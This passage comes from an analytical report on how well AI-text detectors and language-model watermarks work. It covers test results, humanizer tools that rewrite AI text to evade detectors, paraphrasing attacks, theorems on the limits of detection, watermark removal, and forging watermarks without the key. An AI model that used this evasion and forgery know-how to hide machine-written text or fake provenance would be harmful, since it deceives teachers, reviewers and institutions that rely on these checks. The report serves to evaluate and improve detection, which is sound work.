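| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

At a threshold of 0.5, RoBERTa seems to miss the least AI text, but only because it flags nearly everything. OpenAI trained it on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model. OriginalityAI does better with the limits because its earlier threshold was stricter than necessary.

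GPTZero misses 100% of AI texts when its false positive rate must stay below 0.5%, because it can only meet that limit by flagging nothing. It gives most texts an extreme score, so it wrongly flags the same 0.7% of human texts at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A university could use GPTZero on texts like these if it accepts a false positive rate of 1%, but not if it insists on 0.5%.

Pangram's results are very good, though the test conditions favored all the detectors. Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same texts that they used to measure the errors. With only 1,992 human texts, a single wrongful flag is a rate of 0.05%, so the test could not verify error rates as low as the strictest limit they tried, 0.01%. Even zero wrongful flags is compatible with a true rate of around 0.15%. Half the human texts came from novels, and none were student essays or scientific papers. Some of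 the AI texts were probably too easy to detect, such as a printed example in which Claude declines to write a joke.

GPTZero has since rerun the test with its December 2025 version. It reports one false positive each for itself and Pangram, and detection rates of 99.3% and 98.9% respectively. GPTZero came out ahead in a comparison it ran itself, and it acknowledges training on data from the same genres. But its complaint that researchers treat detectors as if they never changed is fair. It argues that a result means little unless the testers name the version they used.

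### Eighteen detectors on peer reviews

Free detectors did much worse in a test on peer reviews. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025, published by the AI conference ICLR in 2026), Yu, Luo and colleagues tested 18 free detectors and no commercial ones. They assembled 788,984 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS. The abstract describes all of these reviews as AI-written, but the paper's tables show that half were written by humans. The researchers work at Oracle, Abridge, Intel and Thoughtworks.

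For the main test, they used only human reviews from before ChatGPT. They set the thresholds on one batch of reviews and measured the errors on another, a stricter method than Jabarian and Imas used. The best of the 18 was Binoculars, which compares a text's perplexity with a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to another model. At a target false positive rate of 1%, each of the other 17 caught less than 20% of the reviews by each of the three commercial models.

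Yu and colleagues also tried a method of their own, called Anchor. It has a language model review the same paper and then measures how close the two reviews are in meaning. These are the detection rates at two target false positive rates:

| Reviews written by | Binoculars, 1% | Binoculars, 0.1% | Anchor, 1% | Anchor, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 17.1% | 88.8% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.5% | 61.5% | 86.5% | 59.7% |
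| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.0% | 43.5% | 81.8% | 59.6% |

If a conference wanted to falsely accuse no more than one in a thousand honest reviewers, Binoculars would miss most of the reviews written by GPT-4o, and Anchor would miss more than a third. Anchor also requires the material that the text responds to. A teacher could use a similar method by having a chatbot answer the essay question and comparing students' essays with its answer, but some honest students will make the same points because they are answering the same question.

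The contrast with Pangram's near-perfect scores is probably due more to differences between the detectors than between the reviews, but it's hard to be sure because the two tests have no detector in common.

### Short passages, unfamiliar texts and new models

Short passages are difficult to classify even when nobody is trying to hide anything, because a few words can decide the score. The word "trombone" raised the perplexity of a five-word sentence from 10 to 100. It would raise the perplexity of a 50-word passage from 10 to only about 12.6, and that of a 1,000-word text from 10 to about 10.1.

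Jabarian and Imas analyzed passages of under 50 words separately. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human-written ones, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. GPTZero missed a fifth of the short restaurant reviews written by Gemini, and Pangram missed about 7%. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of the passages, which is arguably the most sensible way to handle them.

The two designs make different errors on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), a university study supported by Japan's education ministry, tested both. A simple classifier trained on a large public collection wrongly flagged 12% of human texts from that collection, but 46% of human texts in a collection of academic abstracts. Binoculars rarely flagged human texts in a third collection, which included Reddit posts, but it caught only 44% of the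 AI texts there, down from 80% in the first. The researchers' own improved classifier caught 98% of AI abstracts but only 4% of the AI texts in the third collection.

The third difficulty is that the models keep changing. In 2024 Emi and Spero tested Pangram on seven open models it hadn't trained on, and it caught more than 99.6% of each model's texts. They estimated that Pangram would be the only detector to hold up as models became more capable. Two years later, in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram missed most of the rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Detecting rewrites was harder than detecting text a model had written from scratch, but Pangram did well on GPT-5's rewrites.

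GPTZero likewise says that its detector often catches text from new models without an update. This may well be true, since text from most new releases in Nakajima and Mizuno's test was also easy to catch, but nobody knows beforehand which release will be an exception. Measures of style also work less well on some models. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) used 14 simple features, such as variety of vocabulary and sentence length, to separate human from AI text. Their method was right more than 90% of the time for seven of the eight models, but only 79% of the time for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI.

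### Why a "mixed" text has no agreed right answer

All these tests assume that each text has one author, either a person or a model. Many real texts have both. Suppose Asha writes a 400-word essay herself and then has a chatbot polish it, which changes 240 of the words. Ben writes 360 words himself, but the other 40, which contain his main argument, come from a chatbot. Whether a detector should flag them depends on the rule:

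| Rule | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if at least half the words come from a model | Flag | Pass |
| Flag if at least a tenth of the words come from a model | Flag | Flag |
| Flag anything beyond polishing | Pass | Flag |

Even a complete record of who wrote each word wouldn't settle which of these rules is right. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) made such a record for *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*. At the Technical University of Darmstadt, 99 people wrote texts in an editor that logged every keystroke and every contribution by a model. On average, a model wrote half of each text, and the writing switched between human and model about 23 times.

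Dycke and colleagues then scored the same detectors under different rules. One rule counted a text as AI if a model wrote at least half of it. Pangram wrongly flagged 15.5% of the texts below that threshold, and GPTZero 11.5%. These rates are far higher than in the Chicago test, but here the wrongly flagged texts could be almost half AI. Under a rule that allowed AI only for polishing, scored sentence by sentence, Pangram wrongly flagged 60% of the permitted sentences and GPTZero 54%. The researchers counted every verdict other than "human" as a flag, which makes both detectors look somewhat worse. A detector has only the finished sentence to analyze, but whether that sentence is permitted depends on what the writer asked the chatbot to do.

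Detectors could report how much a text has been edited by a model instead of classifying it as human or AI. *MixDetect* (2026) calculates this as the share of the text that a model edited multiplied by how heavily the model edited that share. Light changes throughout an essay (1.0 × 0.2) therefore give the same result as a complete rewrite of one-fifth of it (0.2 × 1.0), so *MixDetect* scores each word to show where the editing was.

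Editing text with AI also affects its style differently from generating it with AI. Shan and colleagues compared 273,420 AI-edited texts with their human originals. AI-generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human text and uses words more evenly, whereas editing makes the vocabulary only slightly more varied and the use of words less even. Their style measures could therefore separate edited text from generated text, but were much worse at separating edited text from human text.

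Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o edit human reviews at four levels of intensity. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars flagged 2.7% of the most lightly edited reviews and 26.4% of the most heavily edited ones. Anchor flagged 2.6% and 82.3%.

Yu and colleagues also had a model reduce human reviews to bullet points and write new reviews from those points. Anchor flagged 18.6% of the new reviews. Yu and colleagues consider the low rate a good result, because the opinions came from a person and the model only wrote them up. But if a conference banned reviewers from having a model write their reviews, Anchor would have missed more than 80% of the violations.

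## What happens to AI-text detectors when writers try to evade them?

The tests described so far used text that nobody had tried to disguise. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how much a mild disguise helps against the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI available in June 2026.

### When a model imitates an author

Epoch AI collected 495 passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 well-known authors. A third of the authors were bloggers, a third were fiction writers and a third were scientists. All the passages were from before 2022, so ChatGPT can't have written any of them.

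Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages per author. For one, the model was given the author's five passages and wrote something new in the same style. For the other, it was given only a short, plain prompt on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted passages. Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that formatting wouldn't reveal a text's source.

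| | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Missed in fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Missed in blogging | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Missed in scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

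The detectors caught almost all the plainly prompted text, though it came from newer models than those in the Chicago test. They were much worse at catching imitations of scientists' writing. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations, and OriginalityAI did worst on GPT-5.5's, missing 13 of 33. These groups are small, so the rates are imprecise.

Epoch AI doesn't explain why science was the hardest genre. One possible reason is that a model imitating a scientist uses more numbers and symbols than it normally would. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that abstracts with more of both get slightly lower AI scores.

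Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a "Mixed" verdict, which classifies a text as part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted these verdicts as misses. A teacher who also investigated mixed verdicts would miss only 6.1% of the imitations with Pangram and 8.8% with GPTZero. Neither detector gave a mixed verdict on a human passage.

A detector that wrongly flagged none of 495 passages could still have a false positive rate of about 0.6%, or somewhat more, since passages by the same author resemble one another. Of the 19 passages OriginalityAI wrongly flagged, 16 were fiction, which is one in ten of the human fiction passages.

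The test covers one kind of evasion at one length and leaves out paraphrasing tools and editing by hand. The vendors may also have changed their detectors since June. The authors were well known, so the models had probably seen more of their work than the five passages, and an unknown student's style might be harder to imitate.

### Humanizers, and what it cost to catch up with them

A humanizer is a tool sold to rewrite AI text so that detectors miss it. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. All three work for Pangram Labs, so they have an interest in the results. They note that two of the four most popular writing apps in OpenAI's store were humanizers at the time.

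They tested detectors on AI-written student essays before and after humanizing. They also trained two versions of their own detector, one of them with humanized texts among its examples. These are the results at each detector's default threshold:

| Detector | AI essays caught | Humanized AI essays caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
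| Pangram Labs, without humanized examples | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Pangram Labs, with humanized examples | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

Masrour and colleagues could easily get humanized text to train their detector on, because companies that sell humanizers to the public also sell them to detector makers. The team used no more text from each tool than a basic one-month subscription allowed, and humanized text made up only 0.68% of the training data.

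The recovery looks less impressive because false positives also rose. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are humanized AI text and the rest are human-written. The version without humanized examples would catch 73 of the 100 and wrongly flag two or three of the other 900. The version with them would catch 97 but wrongly flag about 31, so almost a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

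Much of the gain also came from flagging text more readily. When Masrour and colleagues set both versions to a false positive rate of 5%, the version trained without humanized examples caught 95.7% of the humanized essays, and the version trained with them caught 98.3%. Lowering the first version's threshold alone would have achieved most of the improvement.

The team trained the detector only on humanizers that wrote fluently, because including ones that wrote badly raised the false positive rate to 6%. Pangram (2025) later wrote that it had internal models with near-perfect accuracy on humanized text but didn't release them because they flagged too much human writing.

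Masrour and colleagues then built a humanizer to evade their own detector, but the detector still caught 93.2% of the humanizer's output at the default threshold. An attack by the detector's makers is a useful test, though outsiders with more time or money might evade the detector more often.

Jabarian and Imas provide some independent support. They ran AI passages through one humanizer, StealthGPT, and found that Pangram still missed few of them, while GPTZero and OriginalityAI were vulnerable. According to Pangram's account of their results, GPTZero missed about half or more of the humanized passages in most genres. OriginalityAI missed around 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones.

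### Turnitin's update

Turnitin added a check for AI-paraphrased text in July 2024. On August 27, 2025, Turnitin (2025) announced that its AI detection also covered humanizers. The same day, Pangram published its own figures for 20 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and claimed to catch more than 90% of each tool's output.

Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* quotes Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, as saying that humanizers "leave a statistical trace that can be learned and detected". The company studied the leading tools and trained its model to recognize them. The article adds that outsiders still need to test how well this works.

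If a detector learns to recognize the humanizer instead of the AI text underneath, it may also flag students who wrote their own essays and then humanized them. Some students do this because they are afraid of being wrongly flagged. Masrour and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by adding humanized human essays to the training data and labeling them as human. Chechitelli does not say how Turnitin's detector treats human essays that have been humanized.

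Turnitin didn't apply the new check to old reports. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) told staff to resubmit any essay checked before August 27 for it to apply. The report looked the same as before, so a teacher comparing two students' results would have had to look at the dates to see whether both essays had been through the new check.

### The traces humanizers leave

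A humanizer is software, so it leaves similar patterns in everything it rewrites. Some humanizers are little more than text spinners, which swap words for synonyms. Pangram mentions an essay about "Martin Luther Ruler, Jr.", which is as easy to spot as "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest". Pangram also warns that people writing in a second language sometimes produce such odd phrases, and suggests checking whether the same one appears twice in a document. Masrour and colleagues found that some of the worst humanizers inserted invented citations or rows of question marks.

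Better humanizers are often language models instructed to write like a person, and their output still has a language model's patterns. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small model made ChatGPT's text easier to detect, because the small model added its own patterns. Heavier rewriting moved detection scores towards the threshold but didn't make the texts look clearly human.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a similar failure to evade detection. After Mistral-7B, another small model, rewrote AI texts three times, a RoBERTa detector still caught 95% of them. The rewriting also moved the texts further from human writing on a measure of verb variety, raising their score from 0.766 to 0.924, compared with 0.572 for human texts. By the study's measure, only 13.1% of the events in the original texts survived.

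Unlike spinners and weaker humanizers, the humanizers that produce good prose leave no nonsense that a teacher could underline. The remaining trace is a statistical pattern that only another program can find.

Pangram reports that its detector catches text from fluent humanizers more easily than text from bad ones, and that most of the humanized texts it misses are so garbled that a reader would notice at once. If that is true, a teacher and a detector together would catch more than either alone, because the teacher would spot most of what the software misses. But this is the vendor's own account from 2025, and fluent tools may have improved since.

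Humanizers also change facts. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked whether numbers, names and quoted words in AI texts survived rewriting by 11 commercial humanizers in October 2026. Depending on the tool, 35% to 65% of the documents containing such details lost or changed at least one. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. No tool kept more than four of the 15 quoted passages word for word.

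A changed number looks like any other number, so these errors are much harder to notice than a tortured phrase. Without the AI draft, a teacher could find them only by checking the essay against its sources. Even then, a wrong quotation wouldn't prove much, since honest students misquote too. Most of the 15 quoted passages weren't anyone's actual words, and included sample sentences for asking a manager for a promotion.

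### How long the recovery lasted

Karr and colleagues, at the University of Notre Dame, took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract in two ways and write a new one from the article. Then they ran everything through one humanizer, Undetectable AI. Before this step, Pangram missed 13.5% of the AI versions of recent abstracts and GPTZero missed 38.4%. Afterwards, each missed more than 96%.

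Pangram flagged 80% of the recent abstracts that Gemini had only polished, but hardly any that had gone through the humanizer, including those Gemini had written from scratch. An author who openly used AI for polishing would therefore be much more likely to be flagged than one who had it write the whole abstract and then used the humanizer, which gives authors a reason to hide their use of AI. The polishing went beyond correcting grammar, so some journals might not allow it.

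A year earlier, Pangram had reported catching 90.3% of Undetectable AI's output. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different texts and different versions of both products. Karr and colleagues used only one setting of one humanizer and didn't check whether the abstracts still made sense. The humanized versions were on average 49 words longer than the originals and AI versions they came from, and their vocabulary was less varied. In early 2025, Masrour and colleagues had placed Undetectable AI in their lowest quality group, so some of the abstracts may have been bad enough for an editor to notice.

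By October 2026, Undetectable AI was doing badly again. Wang and colleagues used scores from a public leaderboard that runs humanized texts through seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's output a 13% probability of being human, the lowest of the 11 tools, compared with 96% for WriteHuman's. Detector makers may have since retrained on Undetectable AI's newer output, or the humanizer may do better on academic abstracts than on the leaderboard's essays, emails and blog posts. Buyers can't assume that any given humanizer works, nor can universities count on their detector to catch whichever one their students currently use.

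Researchers have tried to make detectors harder to evade by training a detector and an evader against each other. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, did this with very few training texts. Earlier detectors trained in a similar way fell almost to chance against strong rewriting, while the new one's performance dropped much less. Across four kinds of attack, evasion succeeded about 10% of the time, only 3.7 percentage points lower than with the best earlier method. The attacks also came from researchers, who don't depend on successful evasion to keep customers.

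Another approach is to ask a general-purpose model who wrote a text. Wang and colleagues tried this with a model called Jev on passages from US federal agencies. At a false positive rate of 5%, Jev caught 57% of humanized texts, while four specialized free detectors caught between 5% and 20%. But the team had to choose the threshold for that rate using the same human texts. At the obvious threshold of 0.5, Jev misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI.

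### Two theorems about the limits of detection

In 2023, two groups of researchers centered on the University of Maryland published seemingly opposite answers to whether detection must eventually fail. Both used AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Detectors can also do worse than guessing. When recent models rewrote federal texts in a stiff, formal style, Wang and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39 for two detectors based on perplexity, which means the detectors usually rated the human originals as more like AI than the rewrites.

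Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, asked how high the AUROC of the best possible detector could be. Their answer depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI text. To calculate it, take every possible text, find the difference between the probability that a person writes it and the probability that the model does, add up the differences and halve the sum. Imagine a world with only three possible essays:

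| Essay | Probability from a person | Probability from AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to 0.4, so the TV is half that, 0.2. Labbé's distance between two papers of equal length is the same calculation, using words instead of whole essays.

The detection rate can't exceed the false positive rate by more than the TV. A detector that flags only essay C, for example, catches 40% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones, and no other rule achieves a bigger gap. Sadasivan and colleagues derive from this that:

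AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. With a TV of 0.2, the highest possible curve starts at a detection rate of 0.2, climbs to 1 when the false positive rate reaches 0.8, and stays there. The sloping part has an average height of 0.6 and a width of 0.8, so its area is 0.48. The flat part adds 0.2, for a total of 0.68. That is the highest possible AUROC for this TV, and the best detector for the three essays reaches only 0.63.

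The limit on the gap between a detector's true and false positive rates is easier for a university to use. If the university tolerates a false positive rate of 1% and the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.2, no detector can catch more than 21% of AI texts. For a detector to catch 90% at that false positive rate, the TV must be at least 0.89.

The theorem alone doesn't show that detection will get harder. Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that better models write more like people, which shrinks the TV. They found that the TV shrank as model size increased, both for small networks trained on an artificial language and for GPT-2 models. But nobody can measure it directly on real text because there are too many possible passages. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ passages of ten words. The team therefore sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and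 compared sequences of groups, which may hide most of the differences between human and AI writing.

In tests on real detectors, repeated paraphrasing reduced one RoBERTa detector's detection rate from 100% to 60%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Human raters thought that about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well. The tests date from 2023 and used models that were already weak by the standards of the time.

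Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but point out that a detector may have more than one text from the same source. In the three-essay world, the TV between human and AI writing is 0.2 for single essays, 0.28 for pairs of independent essays, and around 0.9 for sets of 50. As long as human and AI writing differ at all, a detector can tell them apart given enough text. The amount needed grows with 1/TV², so an evader who halves the distance makes the detector need about four times as much text.

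In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped. They also estimated that the best possible detector's AUROC would rise from 0.58 with single words to 0.97 with six-word sequences. The 0.97 is probably too high, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a small collection, so even two sets of texts by the same person would look different.

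Chakraborty and colleagues' main example is a Twitter account whose many posts were all written by either a person or a bot. A teacher usually has only one essay. The essay's sentences give the detector more data, but they aren't independent, and another of their theorems shows that dependence increases the amount of text needed. Collecting a student's essays from the whole semester would help only if the student had used AI for most of them.

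The two results are compatible, and neither predicts how often Pangram or GPTZero will be wrong. Sadasivan and colleagues prove an upper limit on detector performance that depends on the distance between the distributions of human and AI text, which nobody can measure. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this limit rises with more text. Reaching it takes an ideal detector that uses the exact probability of each text under both distributions, whereas real detectors have to learn from examples.

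Test results can at least show when the distance is large. Pangram caught all 297 plainly prompted passages in Epoch AI's test without flagging any of the 495 human ones, which would be nearly impossible unless the TV between those two kinds of text was close to 1. It caught 90% of the imitations, so the TV for those was probably around 0.9 or higher, well above 0.2. A detector's failure is harder to interpret. Pangram and GPTZero missed almost all the humanized abstracts, perhaps because the abstracts were close to human writing, or perhaps because neither detector had yet learned to recognize text from that version of the humanizer. Undetectable AI's poor scores in October make the second explanation more likely.

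## Do watermarks last longer than detectors that look for style?

Style detectors such as Pangram can fail when a new model writes differently, as happened with Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Watermarks should outlast them as models change, because a watermark doesn't depend on the model's style and the operator can plant the same one in every release. Watermarks don't have the same advantage against rewriting, because a vendor can train a style detector on humanized text but can't recover a watermark that the humanizer has removed.

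### How a green list marks a text

The best-known early design comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It slightly changes the scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next word. (Models really pick tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to watermark text as a model generates it. A secret key and the last few words of the text seed a random number generator, which colors a fixed share of the vocabulary green and the rest red. The program then slightly raises the scores of the green words, and the model picks its next word as usual. After "The committee approved the", "budget" might be green and "plan" red, so the model is more likely to pick "budget" than it otherwise would be. The colors may be reversed after a different phrase, and a reader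 sees only normal word choices.

The checker needs the text and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds the green list for each position and counts how many of the words are green. If a text has T words, g of them green, and the green share of the vocabulary is γ, the score is:

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here γT is the number of green words expected by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually falls from that number. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-word text has 140 green words. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z is 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7. About one in 130 million unmarked texts would score that high.

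### What SynthID-Text does differently

Raising the green scores changes the model's probabilities, which can make the text slightly worse. Google's SynthID-Text (Dathathri et al., 2024) can avoid this. It draws several candidate words using the model's ordinary probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each match, the word with the higher value wins, and the values come from the key and the preceding words. The number of candidates doubles with each added round, so three rounds need eight candidates (*MirrorMark*, 2026).

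In a one-round tournament where the model gives "budget" a probability of 60% and "plan" 40%, the two candidates are both "budget" 36% of the time, both "plan" 16% of the time, and one of each 48% of the time. The key gives each word a value of 0 or 1, and ties go to either word at random.

| Values from the key | Chance that "budget" wins |
|---|---|
| "budget" 1, "plan" 0 | 84% |
| "budget" 0, "plan" 1 | 36% |
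| Both 1 | 60% |
| Both 0 | 60% |

These four cases are equally likely, and their average is 60%, the same as without a watermark. But 62% of winners have a value of 1, instead of 50%, and the checker can detect this difference over a long text. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that does change the probabilities.

Google added the watermark to some of Gemini's responses and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of unwatermarked responses. Across nearly 20 million responses, the ratings did not differ significantly. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that Google ran the trial itself, published only totals, and used the setting that preserves quality by design. The trial is good evidence that users don't mind the watermark, but it didn't test whether the watermark survives editing.

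Nemecek and colleagues tested the open version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI has published figures for its own watermark, textGrain, which Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports. Both sets of figures are for a false positive rate of 1%:

| Watermark | Text | Caught at 200 tokens | Caught at 400 tokens |
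|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, open version | Answers to open-ended questions | 39% | 56–59% |
| textGrain | Psychology | about 80% | about 95% |

The texts and models differ, so the table doesn't show that textGrain is better. Nemecek and colleagues scored the texts with a simple average, although Google also supplies a trained detector. Still, 400 tokens is about 300 words, and nobody had edited these texts. In the Chicago test, Pangram missed only 0.15% of Claude Opus 4's passages at the same false positive rate. The best style detector may well catch more undisguised text from a familiar model than a watermark check does.

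### Why the false positive rate comes from arithmetic

The better argument for watermarks is that a watermark check, unlike a style detector, doesn't become more likely to wrongly flag human writing when that kind of writing is unfamiliar. The colors are random, so an unmarked text will have a green share close to γ, as *BiMark* (2025) explains, whatever its author or style.

The university can therefore calculate the threshold for any false positive rate it wants. A threshold of z = 2.33 gives a rate of 1%, and 4.75 gives one in a million, which is far lower than Jabarian and Imas could verify with their human passages. A style detector can flag people writing in a second language because their plainer vocabulary resembles AI text, but they should be no more likely than others to use green words by chance.

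This calculation treats each word as an independent coin toss, which is wrong for repeated text. Suppose a poem consists of one ten-word line repeated 20 times. If seven of the ten words happen to be green, the checker counts 140 green words out of 200 and reports a z of 5.7. About 17% of such lines will have at least seven green words by chance, so the real false positive rate is 17% instead of one in 130 million. Counting each context only once fixes this. The scheme in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) does so by skipping a word whenever the words before it have already occurred, both when adding the watermark and when checking for it.

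The calculation also fails if the key leaks. The theory in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) assumes that users don't have the key. Anyone who has it can deliberately pick or avoid green words, so chance no longer determines the count. The operator can change the key for future text, but a match with the old one would be worthless as evidence.

A trained watermark detector brings back some of the dependence on human samples. Google's optional detector for SynthID-Text is a neural network that learns to distinguish human-written from watermarked text, according to *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025). *TextSeal* (2026) calculates a z-score for SynthID-Text instead.

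Checking for several companies' watermarks raises the false positive rate too. If a university ran ten checks, each with a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 9.6% of innocent essays at least once. Lowering each check's rate to 0.1% would bring the overall rate back to about 1%, but the checks would then miss more AI text.

A correct match can still lead to a wrong accusation. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Correcting a few commas leaves almost no watermark, but a translation carries it throughout because Claude chose every word. A student who writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it will therefore hand in a fully watermarked essay. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same problem for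 press offices that use Claude to tidy their own drafts. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed texts, and a threshold calculated for unmarked text doesn't provide those rates.

### What rewriting does to the mark

Suppose someone replaces 70% of the 200-word text with unmarked words. Of the 60 words that remain, 70% are still green, or 42 words. Half of the 140 new words are green by chance, or 70 words.

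| Text | Marked words left | Green words | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, untouched | 200 | 140 | 100 | 5.7 |
| 200 words, 70% replaced | 60 | 112 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 words, 70% replaced | 600 | 1,120 | 1,000 | 5.4 |

A z of 1.7 is too low to be useful evidence, since about 4% of unmarked texts score at least that high. But in the longer text the same dilution leaves a z of 5.4, because the surplus of green words grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length.

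This works only if the new words replace whole passages. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* notes that changing a word also changes the green lists for the words after it. If each list depends on one preceding word, a surviving word keeps its mark only when the word before it also survives. With 70% of the words replaced at random, only 9% of the words in the text keep their mark (0.3 × 0.3). The z for 2,000 words drops to about 1.6, and getting back to 5.4 would take more than 20,000 words.

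Lists that depend on more words are more fragile. If a quarter of the words change at random and each list depends on the four preceding words, about 24% of the mark remains (0.75⁵). OpenAI hasn't published textGrain's full design, but its results are about as bad as this estimate suggests. Changing 25% of the words cut the detection rate to 17%.

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely but that replacing every word will. Translating the text with other software also removes it. A student who uses a humanizer to get past Pangram may therefore remove the watermark without knowing it was there. In August 2026, a tool that supposedly removed Claude's watermark received more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

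Text rewritten by a humanizer can still have the humanizer's style, which a detector such as Pangram may have learned. A university that checked for both watermarks and style would catch some texts that one method alone would miss, but it would also get the false positives of both.

### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the text significantly worse. They assume two things about the attacker:

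- The attacker can tell whether a text is a good response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the text good, and enough such changes can lead to the full range of good responses.

They prove that strong watermarking is impossible under these assumptions. They also removed the watermarks of three existing schemes for language models with only a minor loss of quality.

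The first assumption may fail when a student knows too little about the subject to tell a good rewrite from a bad one. Software may not do much better, since humanizers often damage facts and quotations. The second assumption is doubtful for texts such as legal contracts, where small changes can easily spoil the meaning and few wordings are equally good, but such texts leave little room for a watermark anyway. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

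There is also the practical objection that someone with an unmarked model that can rewrite and judge an essay well could often have that model write the essay instead. The theorem therefore matters most when the marked model writes much better than the tools available for rewriting.

Nemecek and colleagues sensibly conclude that the theorem refutes the idea of an inescapable watermark but doesn't show that removal is easy. It leaves open how much work removal takes, and a lazy student may hand in watermarked text unchanged, just as plagiarists handed in papers full of tortured phrases.

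### Forged marks and text with little choice

Someone who wants to discredit a writer or an AI company may want to add a watermark to text, rather than remove one as an evader would. The ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* describes an attack in which someone without the key learns from a model's marked output how to put the mark on other text. The probability calculation then fails, as it does when the key leaks, because the green words in the forged text are no longer there by chance.

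An institution that treats a match as proof is therefore more exposed to forgery than one that also asks for drafts. Nemecek and colleagues mention public-key schemes, which let anyone check for a watermark without enabling them to forge one, but SynthID-Text isn't such a scheme.

The mark is also weak wherever the model has little choice. Anthropic's example is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is right. In the one-round tournament, when the model's probabilities are split 60–40 between two words, 62% of winning words have a value of 1. When one word has a 99% probability, only 50.5% do, and the checker needs almost 600 times as much text to reach the same z-score.

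In Nemecek and colleagues' test, the detector did barely better than guessing on computer code, with an AUROC of 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other. The programs were short, and between 25% and 31% of them were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. OpenAI also reports "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics.

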